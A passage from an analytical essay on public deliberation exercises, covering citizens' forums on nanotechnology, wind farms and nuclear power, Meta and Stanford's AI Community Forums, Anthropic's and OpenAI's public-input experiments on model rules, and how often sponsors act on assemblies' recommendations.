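Among people who had an opinion, the share who favoured the technology hardly changed, while the share who thought it too risky doubled. The first group is small, at about 38 people, and Cobb found no statistically significant shift in the balance of opinion. The clearest effect is that people formed opinions. If a sponsor involves the public before people have a view, some of the views they form are likely to be unfavourable.

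Participants also learned to distinguish between uses of the technology. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%. Support for implants that send information directly from one person's brain to another's fell from 31% to 11%. Support for bionic eyes with a zoom fell only from 32% to 29%, but opposition rose from 14% to 36%. Asking participants whether they trusted nanotechnology as a whole would have hidden these distinctions, which they had developed over a month.

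The summary of the forum's report mentions "increased feelings of efficacy and trust", the kind of phrase that gets used to argue for participation. The trust measured was trust in other people, such as whether most people would try to take advantage of you. It rose from 5.0 to 5.14 on a scale from 3 to 6, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The efficacy that increased was people's confidence in their own competence. External efficacy fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

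Trust in the institutions that would manage the technology barely changed. The share of people with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to protect the public from nanotechnology's risks rose from 21% to 28%, but the share with very little confidence also rose, from 26% to 32%, because people who had been unsure had formed an opinion. Confidence in business stayed at 13%.

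Cobb suspects that external efficacy fell because nobody was obliged to act on the recommendations, which the organisers had promised only to circulate. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later chapter about the event, adds that the recruitment material had described the aim as producing recommendations for policy makers, although the forum had no formal link to any. Cobb's explanation is plausible and fits the frustration effect from the laboratory, but there was no second forum with a link to policy for comparison.

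The forum also had no control group, and only 73 of the 89 people originally selected completed both questionnaires. Those who dropped out tended to be richer and better educated. Only 9% of participants were Republicans, compared with 27% of the population, and a more conservative group might have reacted differently to the same material.

### Wind farms and the direction of cause

Studies of wind farms have much larger samples. In 2016, researchers led by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 1,705 Americans living within five miles of a modern wind turbine. Most were content with their local project, and about 8% had a negative view of it. *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) examined which factors were associated with a favourable attitude, focusing on people who had known about the project before construction.

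People thought the planning process was fairer if they had a say in it, if they believed the community could influence the result, and above all if they thought the developer had been open with them. Those who believed in the developer's openness or the community's influence also tended to have a better opinion of the wind farm itself. These links remained after the researchers accounted for people's views of wind energy in general and of how the turbines looked.

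This is the most direct evidence so far of a connection between a fair process and attitudes to a technology, or at least to one local example of it. But people's attitudes to the turbines may affect how fair they think the process was, rather than the other way round. Someone who likes the turbines has little reason to look for faults in how the county approved them, while someone kept awake by the noise may decide in hindsight that the public meeting was a sham.

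An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a wind farm and all went through the same planning process. Half like the turbines and half don't, for reasons unrelated to planning. If 70% of those who like the turbines call the process fair, and 30% of those who dislike them do, then 500 people (350 + 150) call it fair, and 70% of them like the turbines. Among the 500 who call it unfair, only 150 (30%) like the turbines. A survey would find support for the turbines 40 percentage points higher among people who call the process fair, even though the process hadn't changed anyone's mind.

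In the Swedish experiments, people usually rated the same procedure as fairer when they got the result they preferred. Better procedures could also raise perceived fairness, so people's views of a wind farm and of the fairness of the procedure behind it probably affect each other. A single survey can't show how strong each effect is.

Statistical controls help less than they seem to. Controlling for general views of wind energy removes the effect of having always supported it, but not the effect of feelings people have since developed about this particular wind farm, because those feelings are the attitude under study. Many respondents were also recalling a planning process from years earlier. Another analysis of the same survey found that attitudes improved over time partly because newcomers had chosen to move near existing turbines. These newcomers took no part in the planning, and they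 may have replaced some residents who had hated the turbines.

Comparing places with different planning rules avoids part of the problem, because residents don't choose the rules according to how they feel about the finished turbines. Walker and Baxter (2017) compared two Canadian provinces. Ontario had taken most of the power over wind farms away from local councils, while Nova Scotia had encouraged community-owned projects. Support for local turbines was higher in Nova Scotia. But community projects also give local people a share of the profits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of being paid.

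A more convincing study would interview the same people about wind power before a developer arrived, after the planning decision, and once the turbines were running. If those who found the process fair became more favourable than others who had started with the same opinion, reverse causation would be a less likely explanation. Better still, a developer with twenty similar sites could pick ten at random and offer residents there a real choice, such as where the turbines go.

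### Timing, choice and uptake

| Case | Timing | Power of the participants | Response of the sponsor | Opinion of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Nation | Shortly before the decision | To give views | Largely followed farm trials | More concern and more belief in medical benefits among the 77 recruits |
| Shin-Gori | After work had begun | To choose between finishing and stopping | Accepted the result | Majority for finishing the reactors, majority for less nuclear power |
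| Nanotechnology forum | Before most products existed | To write recommendations | No formal response | More worry, hope unchanged |
| US wind farms | Varied | Varied | Varied | Better among people who thought the developer open |

These cases give little support to the usual advice to involve people early. The nanotechnology forum was the earliest, and it left its members slightly less convinced that government listens. The Shin-Gori deliberation took place with nearly a third of the construction work done, yet most participants said they would respect the result. It may matter more whether the decision is still open. Abandoning the work at Shin-Gori would have been expensive but still possible, as Moon had shown by halting it. When GM Nation held its meetings, the crops were not yet being grown commercially in Britain, but most people thought the government had already made up its mind.

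Involving the public early may be inherently difficult, because when a technology barely exists there is often no decision to hand over to them. The forum's participants could say that brain implants needed careful regulation, but no regulator was ready to act on their view.

This comparison is suggestive at best. The exercises differed in timing, power, uptake, country, decade, technology and method of recruitment. With more differences than cases, almost any of them could explain why the Koreans were more willing than the British to go along with the outcome. South Korea's participants were also the only ones chosen from a random sample, and the only ones who deliberated while construction was paused pending their answer.

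Uncontrolled cases can still provide evidence against sweeping claims. Worry about enhancement rose in the nanotechnology forum, and GM Nation's recruits did not become calmer, which counts against the idea that taking part reliably makes people warm to a technology. Nor does learning more seem to reliably turn people against one, since support for finishing the reactors grew by more than 20 points in South Korea. Outside events could have masked a real effect in any one of these cases, but it would take a different coincidence each time.

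The Shin-Gori committee could have used a better design at little extra cost. It had already interviewed about 20,000 people, and fewer than 500 of them took part. If it had phoned a few hundred of the others again in October, it could have compared their change of opinion with the participants' and found out whether people who only watched from outside trusted the government any more for holding the exercise.

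## Exercises that ask the public how AI should behave

Since 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, has held deliberative polls called Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Unlike the Shin-Gori committee, it has used a control group. The October 2023 forum was about how AI chatbots should treat their users. Participants had a better opinion of AI by the end, but the published tables don't show whether they also trusted Meta more.

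### How the 2023 forum worked

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, as Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). About a third of them (5,476) were interested in joining an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who would only answer the surveys. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a later analysis of several such polls, describes the assignment as random. 1,545 people took part in the discussion, and 1,108 people in the control group completed both surveys.

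Participants met by video over a weekend, and software ran the small groups. It managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet participants to speak and intervened if someone was uncivil. The agenda had 38 proposals on questions such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, imitate a human, say offensive things or act as a romantic partner.

The control group also consisted of volunteers, so the design deals with the first round of self-selection. But there was a second round, because only 39% of those invited turned up, while 74% of the control group answered the final survey. Unlike the participants, the control group therefore included many people who would have stayed at home if invited.

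This seems to have mattered most in Germany. Before the forum, German participants and the German control group differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, when chance would produce about two. In each of the other countries, the two groups differed on one to three. Difference-in-differences accounts for unequal starting points, but not for the possibility that people who turn up for a weekend forum would have changed their minds without it.

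The organisers could have dealt with this by also surveying the people who were invited and didn't come. Suppose, with an invented figure, that trust rose by 0.10 points more among everyone invited than in the control group. If the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, the whole difference came from the 39% who attended, and the effect on them was

0.10 / 0.39 ≈ 0.26 points.

As it was, only the people who attended received the second survey.

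Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and concluded that the results apply to each country's whole population. That conclusion is too strong, because around 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. This share seems high for less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and weighting people by age doesn't correct for an unusual interest in chatbots.

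### A better opinion of AI

Meta and Stanford held a second forum on AI in October 2024, about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. It had 887 participants in five countries and a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). At the third forum, in November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses and other wearable devices. All three forums included questions about whether AI had a positive impact on people's everyday life, work and personal life. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) combines the three answers into one measure.

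| Country | Forum | Change in points | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2024, agents | +11.8 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| India | 2024, agents | +11.8 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Nigeria | 2024, agents | +11.5 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| United States | 2025, wearables | +9.0 | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| Spain | 2023, chatbots | +8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2024, agents | +8.4 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
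| United States | 2023, chatbots | +4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Germany | 2023, chatbots | +4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Brazil | 2023, chatbots | +4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| South Africa | 2024, agents | +1.1 | 62.7% | 63.8% |

The share rose in all ten groups, though barely in South Africa. In the American nanotechnology forum, by contrast, worry grew. The subject may explain part of the difference, since Meta's participants discussed products that many of them already used, while the forum's participants discussed brain implants.

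For 2023, however, the report gives no control-group figures on this question, so these are simple before-and-after changes. Even with a control group, most of the national results would have been too small to be statistically significant. If each person's two answers correlated at about 0.5, participants in one country would have had to gain between seven and eight points more than the control group to reach significance. Only Spain's rise of 8.8 points would meet that threshold, and only if the Spanish control group had hardly changed. Across the four countries together, the average rise was 5.6 points and the threshold would be about 4, so the overall result would probably still be significant if the control group had changed little.

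Some of the improvement may also have come from trying chatbots. The share of American participants who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, and the other countries had similar increases. People who first tried ChatGPT that month and found it useful could have come to think better of it without the deliberative poll.

People also learned about the drawbacks of chatbots. After the forum, 69% of the Americans agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, up from 57%. But the knowledge test gives some reason to question whether the better opinion of the technology was well founded. The share who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes things up rose from 34% to 50% in the United States and from 25% to 33% in Brazil. Two-thirds of the Brazilians therefore could not identify one of the technology's best-known faults after a weekend spent discussing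 it, while 82% thought that it had a positive impact. A person can benefit from a chatbot without knowing the jargon, but a sponsor who wanted people to trust AI only as far as it deserves would want more of them to answer this question correctly.

The share of American participants who were positive about AI before their discussions fell from 49.8% in 2023 to 38.2% in 2025. Even after their discussions, the 2025 participants were slightly less positive than the 2023 participants had been at the start. The comparison is rough because the two forums had different participants and subjects, but it suggests that the public's opinion of AI was falling by more than a forum typically raises it. The forums also reached only a few hundred Americans.

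### What the control group changes

Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals about chatbots. The clearest result was for the proposal that a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its service "even if the user is not informed". The table shows how much average support changed on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Change among participants | Change in the control group | Difference |
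|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The control group, which held no discussions, showed half as large a fall as the participants in Germany and more than a third as large a fall in the United States. People in the control group may have been following the news about chatbots, or the first survey may have prompted them to think about the subject.

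Another German result shows that participants' figures can mislead without a control group. Support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69 points among German participants (p < 0.001). It also fell by 0.50 in the control group, and the remaining difference of 0.19 was not significant. The 4.6-point rise in Germans' opinion of AI could also have shrunk if compared with the control group's change.

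The forum did change some opinions. Of the 144 comparisons (36 proposals in each of four countries), 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had 11 of the 30 and the United States only four.

These changes often favored more user control. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the forum increased support for letting chatbots use past conversations if people are told about it and can see and delete their chat history. So participants came to think better of AI while becoming less willing to let its makers act without telling them. A company might read the improved opinion of AI as a gain in trust. The greater insistence on being told suggests that this goodwill was conditional, although people can insist on being informed as a matter of principle, however much they trust the company.

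### Trust in Meta

The forum's organisers evidently collected data on trust. In *Rebuilding Trust?*, Kim, Dale and Tsoir use these data to estimate how the 2023 forum affected trust in other people and in Meta, which sponsored it. They use difference-in-differences, a suitable method for this, but their conference abstract gives no result. The main report on the forum mentions evaluations of the event and of Meta, but does not compare the evaluations of Meta with what participants thought of the company beforehand.

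A null result in this study would be more informative than one from a small citizens' assembly, at least for the four countries combined. If ratings of trust in Meta have a standard deviation of about 2.5, as is usual on a ten-point scale, and people's two answers correlate at 0.5, a study with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls has a good chance of detecting even a small rise of about 0.3 points.

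People in all four countries rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10, but these ratings don't show whether taking part raised their trust in AI. At Britain's meetings on GM crops, most people thought the organisers ran the event well but expected the government to ignore it.

The forum on wearables comes closer to the subject, because it asked who should decide how people use AI glasses. Support for letting companies decide rose from 22.7% to 23.9% for use in public and stayed at 15.2% for use in private. For workplaces and schools it rose from 23.0% to 34.1%, although far more people wanted the workplace or school itself to decide. Over the same discussions, the share who saw AI as a positive influence on their lives rose by nine points. Participants came to see the technology more favorably, but evidently didn't become more willing in general to leave decisions to the companies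 that sell it. Support for having no rules on use in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

Some of the smaller shifts came from undecided people making up their minds. Support for letting governments decide about public use rose by 7.3 points, while the share of people giving no answer fell by 7.4 points and the average score hardly changed. The nanotechnology forum showed the same pattern, which is easy to miss in a headline about growing support.

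### What Meta says it did with the answers

In survey experiments, people viewed a decision more favorably when they read that the sponsor had followed a mini-public's advice. Participants in Drenthe said their trust depended on what the province did next. It therefore matters what happened to the forums' results and whether anyone can find out.

*Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, a page on Meta's website, reports that the forum's results guided features that tell users what the company's AI is doing, such as notifications. It also reports that the results informed Meta's approach to what chatbots remember and helped a team of designers choose a more neutral default for AI agents. None of these descriptions is specific enough for a participant to check. Meta's account of an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality, is easier to check because it names a feature. The company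 says that forum played a direct role in adding mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants wanted agents to remember conversations, as long as users have control, and preferred agents adapted to their region. It calls the consultation an important step towards understanding people's views, but does not mention any product changes.

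The company's summary of the 2023 results was also more favourable than the data. Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the deliberations increased support for letting chatbots use past conversations, as long as people are informed. The share in favour rose in Spain and the United States and fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Compared with the control group, only Spain had a significant increase, and the estimated effect in the United States was zero. Meta was right that most participants supported the proposal, but wrong to credit the discussions with persuading them.

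Meta and Stanford have since promised to report back. The Stanford lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and the company's response. It also said Meta would publish more about how it uses the results and support outside researchers who want to study the data. The calls were a good opportunity to measure trust, because surveys just before and after one would show how people react to learning what the company had done with their advice. A survey on the last day of a forum comes too early to show this.

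### Six companies at once

In November 2025 the Stanford lab ran a joint forum on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but more open to these uses if a person had to approve the final step. They also preferred agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language.

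In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the lab's director, James Fishkin, said of this forum that "we're building trust", but the announcement gives no figure for trust. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports, under the label "Building Trust", that participants' discussions pointed to the importance of transparency and education. That is a view about what might earn trust in AI agents, and it doesn't show that the forum earned any.

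Having six sponsors makes the claim harder to test, because a participant could come to trust PayPal with an automated payment and still distrust Meta with a private conversation. Researchers would have to ask about each company separately. They would also have to ask about a competitor that did not sponsor the exercise, because if trust in that company rose too, it would suggest that participants had come to think better of the whole industry.

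### Writing a model's rules

Meta used its forums to advise product teams. In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to use the public's answers directly in training a model. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the result as a constitution drafted by 1,000 people. Anthropic's partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI and later helped vet the briefing materials for the six-company forum.

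A constitution here is a list of principles used to train a model. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then learns from an AI system's judgments of which of two answers fits them better. Until then, Anthropic had written the principles itself.

For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped participants who tended to vote alike, and the researchers kept statements that had strong support in every group. They then removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded the results as instructions for choosing between two answers. For instance, a statement that AI should not be racist became an instruction to choose the less racist answer. Roughly half the ideas in the finished document overlapped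 with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two scored about the same on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age, disability and race.

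All these tests measured the model, but not whether anybody trusted it or Anthropic more as a result. A measure of trust would have been fairly easy to add, because the experiment had produced two models of similar quality. Researchers could have given people the same model, told half of them that members of the public had written its principles, and recorded how often each half checked the model's answers. They could also have compared the participants' trust with that of people who had not voted.

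Because the experiment selected widely supported statements and dropped those that divided the groups, few participants had to live with a rule they had opposed. This limits what the experiment can show about legitimacy. In the Swedish and Irish experiments, the people a fair procedure had to persuade were those on the losing side.

Little of the public's text can be traced in Anthropic's later models. In March 2024 the company said it had added a principle from this experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. A participant comparing that document with the 2023 votes would struggle to tell which passages, if any, the votes had influenced.

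In 2025, OpenAI ran a project it called collective alignment to find out where people disagreed with its Model Spec, an existing public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked alternative answers to contentious questions and explained their preferences. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then compared the two sets of rankings, which largely agreed. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and rejected or postponed others, including changes on tailored political content and erotica for adults.

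It is easier to trace how OpenAI used the public's input than how Meta did, because readers can compare two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. But OpenAI's project recorded which answers people preferred, not whether being asked changed their view of the company. Agreement with a company's rules is also a poor measure of trust in the company, because someone may like every rule and still doubt that the model follows them.

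### Exercises on government use of AI

The clearest evidence that deliberation can make people more favourable to AI comes from a deliberative poll in Norway, described in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) organised the poll around three possible uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, helping people move from welfare into work, and deciding on parole. They surveyed participants and a control group before and after. Participants became more supportive overall of using AI for these purposes after learning about them.

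A control group makes this better evidence than the before-and-after figures from Meta's forums, but it still concerns support for particular uses of AI rather than trust. A person may support using AI in parole decisions because they have learned how inconsistent human judges can be, without much trust in the prison service or the software. Participants also both learned and had a say, so the result doesn't show which mattered, and a good lecture might have had the same effect.

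A University of Bergen policy brief that cites this research claims more than the poll showed. It states that "to maintain legitimacy and trust among citizens, authorities need to involve citizens" in discussing how and where to use AI. In the poll, some people who discussed AI became keener on it. Showing that authorities lose trust when they hold no such discussion would require a comparison with places that introduced AI without one.

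Belgium's citizens' panel on AI had a broader subject and fewer members. During the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, the government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to say what they wanted from European policy on AI. They learned about the technology, questioned specialists and wrote a joint set of messages for policymakers. Readers can't tell from these messages how the members' trust changed. Even a before-and-after survey of 60 people would have detected only a large change.

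Sample size is also a problem for a more recent American poll. In October 2025 the Stanford lab asked people about regulating software that makes decisions about jobs, health care and housing, using Colorado's AI law as the example. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country, 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. On the same assumptions as before, the change among Colorado participants would have to be about 18 percentage points larger than the change in their control group to be statistically significant. The poll could therefore easily miss a gain in trust in Colorado, where it would matter most because the state's own law was under discussion.

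### When AI runs the discussion

Meta's forums used automated moderation, which is much cheaper than hiring a trained person for every small group but may also affect who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a discussion. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to a human and three to AI, then asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

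People were less willing to join a discussion when AI was in charge of a task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. These effects were larger among people who saw more risk in AI, and smaller among those who saw more benefit to society or tended to think of AI as humanlike. The researchers call this a new "deliberative divide" because it depends on attitudes to AI rather than education or other familiar causes of unequal participation.

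Each respondent saw both kinds of task, which may have drawn attention to the contrast and made the penalty look larger than it would be for someone who received only one invitation. Respondents were also only imagining a discussion, and their reluctance may fade with experience. People who attended Meta's forum rated their small groups highly, but those ratings come only from people who were willing to attend.

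In an exercise about AI, the divide can leave people who are wary of the technology underrepresented. Suppose half the residents of a city are wary of AI, and the city invites 1,000 people to a discussion moderated by AI. If 10% of the unworried accept but only 5% of the wary do, the event will have 50 unworried participants and 25 wary ones, so the wary will make up a third of the group instead of half. Quotas for age and education wouldn't reveal the shortfall. If the participants then reported that they trusted AI more, the organisers would have learned least about the people whose trust they most wanted to gain. A human moderator, or a quota based on attitudes to AI, would reduce the problem.

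### Proposals for larger assemblies

Organisers now want to hold such exercises more often and on a larger scale. Stanford's lab announced another cross-company forum for 2026, with more firms and a wider agenda. The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that the companies developing AI agents shouldn't decide alone how those agents evolve. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a global assembly on AI.

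A company or government could reasonably pay for these exercises just to learn what the public thinks, whether or not they raise trust. Meta learned that, after discussion, more people in all four countries opposed than supported letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Anthropic's public constitution included ideas about disability that the company's own constitution had underplayed.

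The case for using these exercises to build trust is much weaker. Tech Policy Press describes the cross-company forum as a way to help companies build trust and legitimacy with users, but 503 people took part, and the six companies have billions of users. Even in Drenthe, more than half of the residents surveyed had heard nothing about an assembly in their own province.

A global assembly would face this difficulty on the largest possible scale. It would also have no world government to carry out its recommendations, so its influence would depend on states and companies that had made no commitments to it. Like the members of Austria's Good Council, its members might come away feeling no more able to influence politics, unless some of the countries or companies that build the most advanced AI agreed beforehand to act on its advice or at least respond to it publicly.

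## Who controls the exercises and what happens to the results

A company that promises to respond to an assembly usually still chooses the question, hires the organisers and decides which recommendations to act on. Critics therefore suspect that some exercises are rigged or pointless. They often don't distinguish between a company steering an assembly towards the result it wants, using the assembly as cover, and simply not adopting its recommendations. These are different problems and need different evidence.

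Capture means an interested party steers the question, the evidence, the recruitment or the drafting. That party is often the sponsor, but it can also be a campaign group or a company with something to sell. Use as cover means the sponsor holds the exercise to justify a decision it has already made. In ordinary non-adoption, the sponsor considers the advice and rejects some or all of it.

| Problem | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that is not enough |
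|---|---|---|
| Capture | An interested party chose or changed the speakers, question, members or text, and this altered the recommendations | Recommendations that happen to suit that party |
| Use as cover | Contracts, budgets or drafts that had settled the decision before the exercise began | A final decision that matches the sponsor's earlier view |
| Ordinary non-adoption | A decision that was open at the start, and reasons for rejection that address the advice | A low adoption rate |

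Adoption rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the three, because a sponsor can adopt everything recommended by a panel it controls, and an honest sponsor may reject half of what an independent panel proposes.

### How often sponsors act on the advice

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) covers 289 exercises with randomly selected members, but gives data on what became of the recommendations for only 55. In about three-quarters of these (42), public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. They carried out every recommendation in just over a third of the 55 and none in about a tenth.

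The other 234 cases could change this picture completely. If authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in none of them, the share across all 289 would be

42 / 289 ≈ 15%,

and if they had done so in every one, it would be

(42 + 234) / 289 ≈ 96%.

Authorities have more reason to publicise advice they followed, so they probably follow advice less often than the 55 known cases suggest. The OECD also included an exercise only if the authority had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them, as Chwalisz explains in the report's conclusion.

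Climate.Table's *Climate Citizens' Councils* (2025) reports on a less encouraging study from Germany, which found that 57 citizens' councils had only a marginal direct impact on laws and decisions. The climate movement that commissioned the study has started its own citizens' council, so it has an interest in showing that official ones fail. But both findings could be right, because when an authority carries out advice it already meant to follow, the advice counts as adopted even though it changed little.

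Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, partly avoided the OECD's missing-data problem. They picked 39 exercises run by Spanish local councils between 2007 and 2011, took up to 20 proposals from each, and traced what had happened to each proposal by 2014. Formal acceptance of a proposal didn't count unless the council had acted on it. Of 571 proposals, councils fully carried out 36%, modified or partly carried out about 32%, and rejected or dropped about 32%.

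The table shows how likely each fate was for different proposals, according to a statistical model that allows for the other factors.

| Proposal | Rejected | Modified or partly carried out | Fully carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted existing policy | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Challenged existing policy | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Low cost | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Full support from both politicians and officials | 20% | 34% | 46% |
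| Less support than that | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Came from participatory budgeting | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Came from another kind of exercise | 36% | 34% | 30% |

Font and colleagues conclude that councils cherry-pick, choosing proposals that are cheap, convenient or already popular within the council. The support figures may exaggerate this a little, because much of the information came from interviews held years later, when officials may have wrongly remembered supporting whatever went ahead. But councils at least partly carried out 60% of the proposals that challenged their own policy, which is hard to explain if the exercises were only for show.

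Cherry-picking can also make an adoption rate overstate an assembly's influence. Suppose an assembly makes 100 proposals, 50 of which the council had already planned. If the council carries out 45 of those 50 and 5 of the others, the adoption rate is 50%, but the assembly can take credit for little more than 5 proposals.

### The French convention on climate

Between October 2019 and June 2020, the 150 randomly selected members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate worked out how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly to ministers. After receiving them, he rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and repeated the promise for the other 146.

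| Source of the count | Year | Carried out in full | Modified, partial or under way | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French government | 2021 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Courant | 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The government's row comes from Natura Sciences (2021), which reports that officials counted 75 measures as done and 71 as in progress. The figure of 53% rejected comes from *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021) by Courant, a political scientist who observed the convention and compared its proposals with the government's climate bill and its direct orders to the administration. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) counted again four years later in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

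Some of the gap between the two independent counts may be real progress after 2021. Some of it probably comes from how the researchers classified proposals, but measuring how much would require applying the same rules at both dates. The results also depend on which laws and policies are counted, since about 40 of the measures were in the climate bill and others were in the budget, the economic recovery plan or decrees. DW's *France's citizen climate assembly* (2021) reports that more than half of the proposals were missing from the climate law, but the overall adoption rate could still be higher than the rate for that law alone.

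The line between "carried out" and "modified" is also a matter of judgement. The convention wanted every product and service to carry a score for its carbon emissions. The government's bill made that score part of a broader environmental label, which also covers factors such as the use of natural resources. In the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021), the experts who had supported the members counted this as carried out and argued that the broader label had advantages. A stricter reader would call it a modification. According to CDURABLE.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), a network of French climate groups wanted the government to take up every proposal unfiltered, and no modified measure could meet that standard.

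All these counts also give every proposal the same weight. Courant reports that the boldest proposals, such as a tax on heavy vehicles, were missing from the bill. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. If the measures that would have cut emissions most were the most likely to be dropped, even an accurate count overstates the government's response.

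The members seem to have thought so. At a final session in February 2021, attended by 120 of the 150, they gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals, and 2.5 when asked whether its decisions would bring France close to the 40% target in a socially just way. Yet they gave 7.7 to the idea that citizens' conventions improve democratic life. As at Britain's meetings on GM crops, people could think well of the process but not of its sponsor. The government's scores are for one response, and nobody at the session compared them with how much the members had trusted it in 2019.

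France's case looks more like non-adoption, made worse by a broken promise, than like cover. A sponsor looking for cover is unlikely to have wanted a public demand for a dividend tax. Access seems to have been unequal, since an environment ministry representative had 50 minutes in front of the whole convention and a think tank that opposes economic growth had five. But if the ministry was trying to steer the members, it did so badly, because the government later rejected or weakened much of what they proposed.

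### Facebook's last user vote

Unlike Macron's promise, which was broad and vague, Facebook's was precise, and the company kept it exactly. From 2009, any change to its terms that drew more than 7,000 comments went to a vote of all users, according to Reason (2012). The result was binding if at least 30% of users took part and advisory otherwise.

In November 2012 Facebook proposed new terms that, among other things, abolished these votes. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, gave the company's account of what followed. Over seven days, 668,872 people voted, and 589,141 of them (88%) wanted to keep the existing policies. Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result needed about 300 million voters, or

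300,000,000 / 668,872 ≈ 450

times as many as took part. The company adopted the new terms.

Facebook had good reason to expect this, since only about 600,000 of its 200 million users (0.3%) had voted in 2009, three-quarters of them for the terms the company wanted. Its chief lawyer said then that it would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but the figure was still 30% in 2012. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reports that 342,632 people voted in June 2012, most of them against another set of changes, and the company adopted those too. Low turnout and a lack of power probably reinforced each other, since people have little reason to vote when the result can't bind anyone.

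Facebook had drafted its decision before the vote of December 2012, and the rules gave users no realistic chance of stopping it. That comes close to using the vote as cover, although Facebook had published the rules and did not hide the result. The voters were a tiny, self-selected group, so their 88% is poor evidence of what a billion people wanted. Facebook would have learned more from a random sample of a few thousand users. Schrage said that written comments and talks with regulators had led to some clarifications, for instance on how Facebook shares information with its affiliates. Comments may therefore have had slightly more effect than votes.

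### Toronto, Amsterdam and Ottawa

Governments and their contractors also tend to settle the main question before they consult the public, and leave smaller ones open. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a district full of sensors and other new technology on 12 acres beside Lake Ontario. Sidewalk Labs paid for the planning and ran many of the public meetings about its own proposal. The agency had already picked the company and the general idea before residents attended those meetings.

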